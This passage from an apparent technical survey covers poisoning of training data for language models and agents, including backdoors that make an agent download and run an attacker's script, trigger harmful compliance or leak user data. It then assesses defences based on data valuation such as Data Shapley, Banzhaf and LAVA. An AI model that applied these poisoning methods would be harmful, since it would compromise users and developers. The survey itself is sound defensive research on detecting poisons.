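Earlier research on pretraining measured poison as a share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that 0.1% was enough for three of four attacks to leave a measurable effect after further training had turned the model into a chatbot. For an attack that makes the model produce gibberish, 0.001% was enough. If an attack's success depends on this share, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant.

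Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in experiments where 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size and 100 failed. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and for the two smallest sizes they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

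They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss above, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already indicated visibly degraded text, and 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern held for other behaviours. When Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger, success depended on how many poisons the model had seen, at rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples,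 which offsets the dilution. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

When the number of poisoned documents stays constant, the base-rate problem from the first section gets worse as models and their training data grow. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the smallest model trains on some 7 million documents and the largest on 155 million, with 250 poisons in each case. A filter that catches 95% of poisons and wrongly flags 5% of clean documents would flag about 237 poisons in both collections, along with 357,000 clean documents in the smaller and 7.7 million in the larger. People could not review that many flags, though deleting the flagged documents automatically may still be acceptable. For half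 of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 30,000 for the smallest model and one in 650,000 for the largest.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisons before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into the training set, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

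A related question is how fast the harm shrinks as a filter removes poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied it for general damage to a model's predictions on clean text, not for backdoors. If ε is the share of poison, the relative rise in perplexity in their training runs was roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

In theory, *a* should be 2, because the loss is flat at the best parameters for clean data. A small shift in the parameters therefore raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift, and the shift is proportional to ε. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and over the course of training. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare, extreme examples, and reproduce it in a regression model whose data have a heavy tail described by a number *q*. In that model, *a* equals *q*/(*q* + 2)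 when parameters and examples grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/*q* when examples are far more plentiful. With *q* = 4, *a* is 2/3 in the first case and 3/2 in the second, so removing nine tenths of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of about 5 or 32, compared with 100 if *a* were 2. The link from this regression model to real language models is still a hypothesis.

### From a web comment to a finished chatbot

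At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for inserted comments, about 0.13% of crawled pages, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Most of those pages have no comments at all, but automated posting could handle that many attempts. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they don't work for this attack because the crawler does not extract their text.

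Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poisons but left in about two thirds of the planted claims that read like ordinary opinion.

To test how such comments affect a model, the team pretrained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this tuning, while the two largest kept less than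 15%. Poisoned training data may therefore have little effect on the finished chatbot.

Searching the training text for the planted content will not always work either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of a model's training tokens with other text, which made the model learn a secret response that appears nowhere in the data.

### Backdoors that run commands

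An agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of its output is carried out as actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to operate a computer's command line, in three stages: imitation of good responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

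The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type during normal work. The path trigger worked just as well with paths that were not in the poisoned examples.

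The headline result, 92.7% for the largest model, needs careful reading. Hu and colleagues ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared in any of the 32 responses. They argue that this is the right measure because an attacker needs only one success among many users. The rate per attempt is much lower:

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
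|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Some requests set off the backdoor far more readily than others. About 7% never set it off in 32 attempts, whereas practically all would have done so at least once if every request had the same 50.9% chance on each attempt. The figures are averages of three training runs, which differed widely, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model with the file path.

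Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of command-line requests and matched clean models on general benchmarks. The backdoor was also hard to see straight after pretraining, when the success rate for the largest model and the file path averaged 30.2%. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, which taught the model the format in which agents receive requests, and hardly changed in the two later stages.

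The most effective poisons were ordinary technical prose that stated the association as fact. Poisons written as chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise by their formatting, reached only 3.2% with the file path. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall, and they put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run.

Their own data partly contradict the point about recall. In a single series of runs with the rare string, lowering the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of tokens cut the success rate in 32 attempts from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter with 90% recall would have had much the same effect. The team did not test lower rates with the file path, the more dangerous trigger, so it is unknown whether that attack would weaken as much.

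This study also does not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training set contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. The smallest amount tested was 2,500 documents, which had about as many tokens in total as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. With that amount, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts. Making a model write gibberish evidently takes far less poison than planting a command that survives later training.

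Results are also mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that poisoning was more successful in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted bias in later training. Wan and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to false praise but less vulnerable to general failure, and *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship. The experiments differ in the behaviour planted, the variety of the poisons and the amount of clean text, any of which could explain the mixed results. For example, Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. Their largest model is also small by current standards, so extrapolating to commercial agents is a guess.

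Attackers who can reach the later stages of training have an easier task. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time, and that four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs and outputs, did not prevent this. An attacker can also poison the data without contributing to the dataset directly, by hiding instructions in a web page that hijack an agent whose recorded actions will later serve as training examples.

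Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger for coding agents in *Trained to betray*. They warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can both lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Screening the training data can help only against poisoned datasets, because a developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint usually has no access to the examples that planted the backdoor.

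## Valuing each example by retraining: leave-one-out and Data Shapley

A defender can measure an example's effect by retraining the model without it and comparing the two models on test inputs. The method applies to any kind of model and requires no assumptions about how the attack works. The result depends on the choice of test inputs and on the other examples in the training set.

### Utility and the leave-one-out score

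Let *D* be the whole training set and *S* any subset of it. The utility U(*S*) is usually the accuracy that a model trained on *S* alone reaches on a chosen set of test inputs. U(∅) is the score with no training data at all. The leave-one-out score of an example *z* is

LOO(*z*) = U(*D*) − U(*D* without *z*)

The score is positive if the model does better with *z* and negative if it does worse. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who used it in 1982 to check linear regressions for outliers.

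Leave-one-out undervalues redundant examples. If a training set contains 200 nearly identical pictures of a dog, removing one hardly changes accuracy, so each picture scores about zero even if the model would fail without the group. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove that every example in a group of two or more scores exactly 0 in an idealised case where the model can learn everything the group offers from any one member. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the problem with a handful of points in clusters, where only the point alone in its cluster has a non-zero score.

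### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed measuring what an example adds to many smaller training sets as well as to the full one. They took the formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had used it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the players are training examples and the winnings are utility. The Data Shapley value of *z* is

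φ(*z*) = (1/*n*) · Σ [U(*S* ∪ {*z*}) − U(*S*)] / C(*n*−1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the training set that does not contain *z*. The training set has *n* examples, and C(*n*−1, |*S*|) of the subsets without *z* have the same size as *S*. Dividing by this count gives the average contribution of *z* at each size, and the factor 1/*n* then averages over the sizes from 0 to *n*−1. Leave-one-out uses only the largest size, *n*−1.

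Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies these four axioms. An example that never changes the utility gets a value of 0. Two examples that contribute equally to every subset get equal values. If the utility is the sum of two other utilities, each example's value is the sum of its values under those two. The values of all the examples add up to U(*D*) − U(∅).

The first three alone do not fix the formula, even up to a constant, because leave-one-out also satisfies them. Ghorbani and Zou listed only these three and stated that they were enough. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes all the scores that satisfy the three, which game theorists call semivalues. Each semivalue is a weighted average of the contributions of *z* to different subsets, with weights that depend only on subset size.

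### Estimating the values from random orders

The exact formula requires a model for each of the 2^*n* subsets of the *n* training examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the Shapley value by shuffling the training set, adding the examples one at a time and retraining after each addition. They credit each example with the change in utility it produces. Over many random orders, the average credit approaches the Shapley value, because an example is equally likely to be added at any position and every set of a given size is equally likely to precede it.

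They also stop early. Each new example tends to matter less as the training set grows, so once the utility comes within a small tolerance of U(*D*), the program records a contribution of 0 for each remaining example in that order and starts a new order. They set the tolerance by how much the score varies when they resample the test set. Even with this shortcut, Jia, Wu and colleagues could handle only about a thousand examples, with simple models, in *Scalability vs. Utility*.

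Early stopping can fail when a defender is looking for a backdoor, because it assumes that the utility gradually approaches its final value. On inputs with a trigger, a poisoned model may do as badly as an untrained one. U(∅) is then already close to U(*D*), and the program stops before adding any examples.

Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on mislabelled data, the simplest form of poisoning. They flipped the labels of 600 of 3,000 emails in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 clothing pictures, then inspected the examples in each dataset from lowest value to highest. Data Shapley put the mislabelled examples near the front in all three datasets. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers but little better than random inspection on the other two.

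The values also depend on the test inputs. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 pictures from an image search, but measured utility on pictures taken by medical experts. Deleting the training pictures with negative values and giving more weight to those with high values raised accuracy on other expert pictures from 29.6% to 37.8%.

### A backdoor among three examples

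Suppose a training set consists of two clean examples, A and B, and one backdoor poison, P. On clean test inputs, accuracy is 50% with no training data, 70% with either A or B alone, and 90% with both. Adding P never changes this accuracy. A and B each add 20 points whether or not the other is present, so leave-one-out and Data Shapley both give A and B a value of 20 points each and P a value of 0.

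On inputs that carry the trigger, the models trained without P are as accurate as before, but every model trained with P scores 10%. The three examples can be added in six orders. P comes first in two of them and lowers accuracy from 50% to 10%, second in two and lowers it from 70% to 10%, and last in two and lowers it from 90% to 10%. The Shapley value of P is the average of −40, −60 and −80, which is −60. A adds 20 points when it comes before P, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so A is worth 10, and so is B. The three values add up to −40, the difference between 10% with all the data and 50% with none.

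The two calculations differ only in their test inputs. Accuracy on a clean reference set therefore cannot reveal a backdoor. More retraining does not help, because every semivalue gives 0 to an example that never changes the utility. Among three examples, 0 is still the lowest value, but in a real dataset many clean examples have values near 0 and the mislabelled ones have values below it. Mixing a few triggered inputs into the reference set helps only a little. Values add up in the same way as utilities, so if one test input in a hundred carries the trigger, P's value is −0.6.

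Real poisons may not be as neutral as P. In the *BadNets* experiments, one trigger lowered the model's accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs by 12 percentage points. The small subsets in the Shapley formula might also expose some poisons. A model trained on very few examples could learn from a stop sign labelled "speed limit" that stop signs in general are speed-limit signs, which would lower its accuracy on clean inputs. Clean-label poisons would be harder to expose this way.

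### Two identical poisons

An attacker rarely relies on a single poisoned example. If the training set also contains Q, an identical copy of P, and either one alone lowers accuracy on triggered inputs to 10%, then removing just one of them leaves accuracy at 10%. Both therefore have a leave-one-out score of 0, and the defender misses the backdoor even when measuring accuracy on triggered inputs.

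Data Shapley still detects it, because P lowers accuracy in every order in which it comes before Q. The two poisons share the blame:

| Example | Clean inputs, both scores | Triggered inputs, one poison: leave-one-out | Triggered inputs, one poison: Shapley | Triggered inputs, two poisons: leave-one-out | Triggered inputs, two poisons: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
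| B | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| P | 0 | −80 | −60 | 0 | −26.7 |
| Q | 0 | (absent) | (absent) | 0 | −26.7 |

With *m* identical poisons, each poison is worth −40(*m*+2) / (*m*(*m*+1)), and A and B are each worth 20/(*m*+1). If *m* is 50, a poison is worth −0.82 and a clean example 0.39. The poisons still rank last, but the gap has shrunk from 70 points to 1.2.

*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to this sharing because a data seller could copy someone else's dataset, add the copy to the original and collect half of the value without contributing anything. Sharing can also make a lone mislabelled example look worse than any single member of a large group of poisoned examples.

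Defenders can avoid the problem by valuing whole groups. If P and Q came from the same contributor and the defender treats them as one unit, that unit has a leave-one-out score of −80 and a Shapley value of −60, as P did alone. This fails if the attacker spreads the poisons over many accounts. A group can also score badly without being poisoned. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Their explanation was that age, normally the best predictor, differed little there between healthy people and patients.

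### Finding real poisons with random subsets

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that redundancy hides real poisons too. They added 50 poisons with a visible trigger to CIFAR-10 and studied an input that the model misclassified as a result. They defined utility as the model's confidence in the wrong answer, so a poison has a positive value here. Removing up to half of the training data at random left this confidence unchanged, which implies a leave-one-out score close to zero for every example. The confidence collapsed only as the training subset shrank from about 50% to 10% of the data.

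They could not know that range in advance, so they drew random subsets of many sizes and trained a model on each. They then fitted a regression to predict the confidence based on which examples the subset contained. An example's coefficient estimates its average effect across subset sizes. That average would be its Shapley value if every size had equal weight.

The regression, known as LASSO, sets most coefficients to zero. This suits a poisoning attack, where only a few examples should matter to the wrong answer. It also allows the team to train fewer models than there are examples, although this dataset still took about 12,500 models. To decide how large a coefficient must be to count, they paired each example with a random variable that has no effect on training. The coefficients of these variables show how large a coefficient can get by chance.

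In this test, 96.9% of the flagged examples were poisons, although only one example in a thousand was poisoned. The filter in the first section's base-rate calculation had a precision of 1.9% at the same poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues started from an affected input, which was a great advantage. Precision was at least 95% in all their tests, which included user-level label flipping and triggers in product reviews. When they mixed three attacks with 20 poisons each, an input affected by one attack led mainly to that attack's poisons.

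Recall varied more. The method found all 10 poisons of a feature-collision attack among 4,960 pictures, but only 54.4% of the 50 triggered ones. It found 87.1% of these when the team fine-tuned the existing model on each subset instead of training from scratch, which let them produce more models. This difference could decide whether the attack still works. At 54.4% recall, about 23 poisons remain, and random halves of the data, with about 25, still had the full effect. At 87.1%, six or seven remain, which is near the bottom of the range in which the effect collapsed. The comparison is rough because the random subsets also contained less clean data.

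Grouping also helped. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 product reviewers into 300 groups and poisoned two of the groups. They searched first for the poisoned groups and then for individuals within them, reaching nearly 100% precision and 60% recall with about 1,500 models. With that many models, the ungrouped method had found nothing.

### Noise between training runs

All these scores are differences between models, but training on the same dataset produces a different model each time because the initial parameters and the order of examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single comparison therefore cannot show whether a difference comes from removing an example or from chance.

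Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose accuracy typically varies by 0.3 points between runs and removing an example changes it by 0.01 points. The difference between two averages of *R* runs each has a standard error of 0.3 · √(2/*R*). Just making that error as small as the effect takes 1,800 runs with the example and 1,800 without it. *LoRIF* (2026) reduces some of the noise by giving the models it compares the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. Its tests still took 2,550 training runs to measure leave-one-out values for 50 text sequences on a small language model.

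Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that the average may be the wrong measure. In a small regression problem, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A defender who compares only averages would miss an example like this, such as a poison that makes an attack succeed in only some runs.

Retraining noise also distorts tests of the scores. Researchers often check a score by correlating its predictions with the results of retraining on random subsets, and noise lowers the correlation even if the score is good. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by measuring the variance across repeated runs on the same subset and subtracting it.

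Wang and Jia measured how much the randomness of training affects the rankings by valuing 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in that randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

They proposed replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power:

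β(*z*) = (1/2^(*n*−1)) · Σ [U(*S* ∪ {*z*}) − U(*S*)]

The Banzhaf value sums over the same subsets as the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight, whereas the Shapley formula gives each subset size the same total weight. There is only one subset of the largest size, so noise in the model trained on it has a large effect on the Shapley value. No single model has much effect on the Banzhaf value, and its rank correlation between runs was 0.856.

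The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. The defender trains models on random subsets, each of which includes every example with probability one half. The estimate for *z* is the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every model contributes to the estimate for every example.

Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue in the worst case. They define the safety margin as the smallest total error in the utilities that can reverse the order of two examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every subset size. For ten examples, their formulas give a margin of τ for leave-one-out, 5.8τ for Shapley and 16τ for Banzhaf. The Banzhaf margin grows as 2^(*n*/2), but this is less impressive than it looks because the total error over all 2^*n* subsets grows at the same rate.

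A stable ranking can still be poor at identifying mislabelled examples. In another test, Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the examples in each of 13 datasets and flagged the 10% with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the flags were correct with Banzhaf, 15.2% with Shapley and 8.6% with leave-one-out, compared with 10% expected from random flagging. Banzhaf had the best result on only six of the 13 datasets. On a fraud dataset, 47% of its flags were correct, compared with 65% for Shapley.

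Duplicated poisons should be especially hard to detect with the Banzhaf value. Nearly all subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so nearly all include some copies of a poison that has many. With ten identical poisons in the example above, each has a Shapley value of −4.4 but a Banzhaf value of only −0.12. Lin and colleagues' backdoor worked just as well with half the data, which also suggests this problem. The Banzhaf value, though more robust, may therefore put almost all its weight on subsets in which no single poison makes a difference. Wang and Jia tested mislabelled examples, not backdoors, so this remains a prediction.

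### When the ranking helps and when it is no better than chance

Even exact, noise-free Shapley values lose much information, because they compress the utilities of 2^*n* subsets into *n* numbers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give an example with three data owners. In one case, each owner has data on a different third of the test inputs, and any two owners together score 2/3. In the other, owners 1 and 2 have the same data, which covers two thirds of the inputs, and owner 3 has data on the rest. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But in the second case, owners 1 and 3 together score 1, while owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3, and a buyer can't tell from the values which pair to choose.

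They prove that this problem is general. Suppose a rule uses only the Shapley values to decide which of two datasets has the higher utility. If the utility function is unrestricted, the rule's worst-case accuracy when the first dataset is better and its worst-case accuracy when the second is better add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The result also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

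Utility functions in machine learning have structure, however, and Wang and colleagues also prove that Data Shapley selects data optimally for one class of them. Suppose the data consist of good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the training set. Data Shapley then ranks every good example at least as high as every bad one, and keeping the top-ranked examples gives the best possible dataset of that size.

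Their experiments with logistic regression are consistent with this. On clean datasets, the subsets that Data Shapley selected were about as good as random ones, and sometimes worse. When they flipped a large share of the labels, the selected subsets matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

In the example with P and Q, the condition holds on triggered inputs, where replacing a poison with a clean example can only raise accuracy. Duplicating a poison therefore does not change the correct ranking, but it makes the differences so small that noise can change the estimated ranking. If the defender has only clean inputs, a backdoor poison and a redundant clean example may both leave accuracy unchanged, in which case the theorem allows them to tie.

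Bai and Zhi explain why Data Shapley does poorly on clean data. It can give its highest values to several examples that teach the model the same thing, which makes a small selection redundant. When they selected ten examples from data with ten classes, those with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average, while a method that selects for variety covered 9.7. Data Shapley did much better when they chose an equal number of examples from each class. Redundancy matters less to a defender who wants to remove a few harmful examples and keep everything else.

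Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, attribute the problem to using a single accuracy figure for many different test inputs. Two examples can have the same value even though one helps with cats and the other with ships. Tian and colleagues therefore compute separate Shapley values for each test input, because whether a training example helps or harms on a single input rarely depends on the rest of the training set. They then choose a set that does well across the inputs, giving less credit to examples that help on inputs the set already handles. Separate values are also useful to a defender, because a poison that harms one input stands out in the values for that input even if its effect on the average is negligible.

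## Valuing examples against a trusted sample without retraining

Data Shapley takes a lot of compute because it requires so much retraining. KNN-Shapley keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the model with a classifier that needs no training. LAVA measures how far the training set lies from a reference set, without using a model's performance. Either method can score 100,000 pictures within hours, but the quality of the reference set limits the quality of the scores.

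### Replacing the model with its nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the *K* training examples whose embeddings are closest to the input's and takes a vote among their labels. It has no parameters to fit, so "training" it on a subset just means restricting the search to that subset. For a single reference input, the utility U(*S*) is the number of examples among the *K* nearest members of *S* that share the input's label, divided by *K*.

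*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) showed that this utility makes exact Shapley values cheap to compute. The program sorts the *N* training examples by their distance from the reference input, nearest first. Let m(*i*) be 1 if the *i*-th nearest example has the same label as the reference input, and 0 otherwise. The values then follow one by one, starting from the farthest example:

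φ(*N*) = m(*N*) / *N*

φ(*i*) = φ(*i*+1) + [(m(*i*) − m(*i*+1)) / *K*] · [min(*K*, *i*) / *i*]

The second line compares two neighbours in the ranking. Swapping example *i* for example *i*+1 changes the vote only if their labels differ and fewer than *K* of the *i*−1 closer examples are in the subset. Under the Shapley weights, the number of closer examples in the subset is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to *i*−1, so it is below *K* with probability min(*K*, *i*)/*i*. If the swap changes the vote, it changes the utility by 1/*K*.

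Suppose the reference input is a clean stop sign, *K* is 2, and the training set has five pictures, one of them a *BadNets* poison:

| Rank by distance | Picture | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign | Stop | 0.25 |
| 2 | Stop sign with a yellow square | Speed limit | −0.25 |
| 3 | Stop sign | Stop | 0.25 |
| 4 | Stop sign | Stop | 0.25 |
| 5 | Speed-limit sign | Speed limit | 0 |

The values add up to 0.5, as they should, because one of the two nearest labels is correct. The poison is the only picture with a negative value.

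A backdoor does not reduce a neural network's accuracy on clean inputs, because the network can learn to predict "speed limit" only when a square is present. A nearest-neighbour classifier can't learn that exception. If the square hardly changes the embedding, the poisoned images lie among the clean stop signs and add wrong votes when the classifier labels a stop sign. This classifier is therefore better for finding this kind of poison. It has no such advantage against a clean-label backdoor, where the poisoned images have the same label as the images around them.

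With many reference inputs, the program repeats the sort for each one and adds up the values. Each sort takes on the order of *N* log *N* steps, and the 2019 paper tested the method on up to 10 million examples. Early versions that gave closer neighbours more weight were much slower. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for models that predict numbers, and after the sort, the algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to *N*.

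The embeddings come from a network pretrained on other data. Jia and colleagues require this because the values would otherwise not be true Shapley values. It also helps against poisoning, since a network trained on the suspect data might already have learned the trigger. Jia and colleagues tried five pretrained networks, and the choice made little difference. With all five, the nearest-neighbour version of leave-one-out did about as well as random, because it assigns zero to every example outside the *K* nearest.

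### Removing watermarks

Jia and colleagues tested KNN-Shapley on watermarks, unusual examples that a developer plants in the training data to prove later that a model is theirs. A watermark works like a backdoor with a harmless purpose. The training set had 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, 10% of them watermarks.

Average values did not separate the watermarks from the clean pictures, because both had low values on some reference pictures. The team therefore scored each training picture by its highest value on any reference picture and removed those with the lowest scores. A clean digit usually helps classify at least one similar reference digit, while a watermark resembles none of them. This score found watermarks better than every other method compared, including leave-one-out and two estimates of Data Shapley.

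The result is encouraging, but the team chose the maximum after seeing that the average had failed. A defender who does not know what the poisons look like would not have that information when choosing. Clean pictures that resemble nothing in the reference set would also get a low maximum.

### Harmful examples with positive values

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* that removing only the examples with negative values leaves many harmful ones in place. In a set of 10,000 sentences from film reviews, removing the 1,452 with negative values raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 72.7% to 81.6%. Removing another 4,548 with small positive values raised it to 89.8%.

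Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the recursion's starting point, the value of the farthest example. This value is 1/*N* if the example's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so it is never negative. The farthest example can affect the vote only in subsets of at most *K* examples, where every example counts as one of the *K* nearest neighbours. No one would train on so few examples, but the recursion includes this value in the value of every closer example.

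Their correction ignores subsets with fewer than *T* examples. It gives the *T* farthest examples a value of 0 and starts the recursion at the next one. They set *T* to *N* − 2*K*, so with *K* = 10, only the 20 training examples nearest to a reference input can get a nonzero value from that input. Across nine datasets, the average share of harmful examples with positive values fell from 56% to 10%.

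The correction also improves the ranking. Removing the lowest-valued 20% of each dataset gave an average accuracy of 89.3% with the corrected values and 86.2% with the original ones. These tests used ordinary data and randomly changed labels, not deliberate attacks. "Harmful" meant harmful to a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Measuring the distance between two datasets

LAVA compares the training set with the reference set using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods as efficiently as possible. The training examples are like equal piles of sand, and the reference examples are like equal holes that together hold exactly all the sand. The Wasserstein distance between the two datasets is the smallest average distance the sand can travel to fill the holes. It is small if every training example has similar reference examples nearby.

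The distance must take account of labels as well as pictures. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, define the cost of moving sand from a training example (x, y) to a reference example (x′, y′) as

C = d(x, x′) + c · W(y, y′)

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, and c sets the weight of the labels. W(y, y′) is itself a transport distance between all training pictures labelled y and all reference pictures labelled y′. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck" because pictures of cats are more like pictures of dogs. Both terms are needed. When Just and colleagues gave the embeddings 100 times as much weight as the labels, the method was no better than random at finding mislabelled pictures.

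Under assumptions about how smoothly the model and the labels vary, the LAVA paper proves that a model's loss on the reference data is at most its training loss plus an error term and a term proportional to the distance between the training and reference data. This justifies using the distance in place of utility, but only for performance on clean data. The theorem does not show that LAVA will find a backdoor. LAVA can find one only if matching the poisoned examples to clean ones adds a lot to the distance.

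### A price for each example

Finding the cheapest plan is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The solver also produces a dual variable for each example, which works like a price: it indicates how fast the total cost would rise if that example held more sand. LAVA compares the price f(*i*) of each training example with the average price of all the others:

score(*i*) = f(*i*) − average of f(*j*) over all *j* ≠ *i*

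An example with a high score moves the training set away from the reference set. An example's value is its score with the sign reversed, and the defender removes the examples with the lowest values first. Solving the transport problem once gives the scores of all the examples, so the defender doesn't need to solve it again with each one left out.

Suppose the training examples are points on a line at 0, 1 and 9, and the reference examples are at 0, 1 and 2. Optimal transport leaves the mass at 0 and 1 in place and moves the mass at 9 seven units to 2. One valid set of dual potentials for the training points is 0, 1 and 9. Subtracting the average of the other two potentials from each one gives scores of −5, −3.5 and 8.5. The point at 9 has the highest score, so it is the one to remove.

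Prices of 4, 3 and 9 are equally valid, however, and give scores of −2, −3.5 and 5.5. The outlier still scores highest, but the other two points swap ranks. This happens because adding sand to the outlier raises the cost at a rate of 8.5, while removing sand lowers it at a rate of only 5.5.

In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) criticise LAVA for this ambiguity. For speed, LAVA also uses an approximate solver that spreads the transported mass slightly, which introduces further error. In one comparison, only 60 of LAVA's top 100 examples were among the 100 whose removal would change the distance most. The objection matters more for examples that differ only slightly from clean ones, as many poisons do, than for extreme outliers.

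LAVA, unlike leave-one-out, should still detect poisoned examples that are duplicated, because each identical copy gets the same high score rather than a share of it. Just and colleagues note that copying a single example many times increases the distance between the datasets.

### Two attacks on CIFAR-10

Just and colleagues tested LAVA on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. They used 10,000 clean pictures as the reference set and trained the feature extractor on those alone. In one test, 2,500 training pictures carried the Trojan square and the false label "airplane". In another, they blended a photograph of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs, a feature-collision attack meant to make the model classify that cat as a frog. They also tested a backdoor on 35,888 pictures of traffic signs, blending a cartoon cat into 1,764 of them and changing the labels of those pictures.

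They report a "detection rate", which they define as the share of removed pictures that are bad. That would be precision, but their numbers only make sense as recall. They give a rate of 80% after removing 11,000 pictures from a dataset with just 50 poisons. Read as recall, the results imply the following:

| Attack | Poisons | Pictures removed | Poisons found | Precision | Clean pictures lost | Poisons a random removal would find |
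|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan square | 2,500 (5%) | 10,000 | At least 2,000 | About 20% | About 8,000 | 500 |
| Feature collision | 50 (0.1%) | About 11,000 | 40 | About 0.4% | About 10,960 | 11 |
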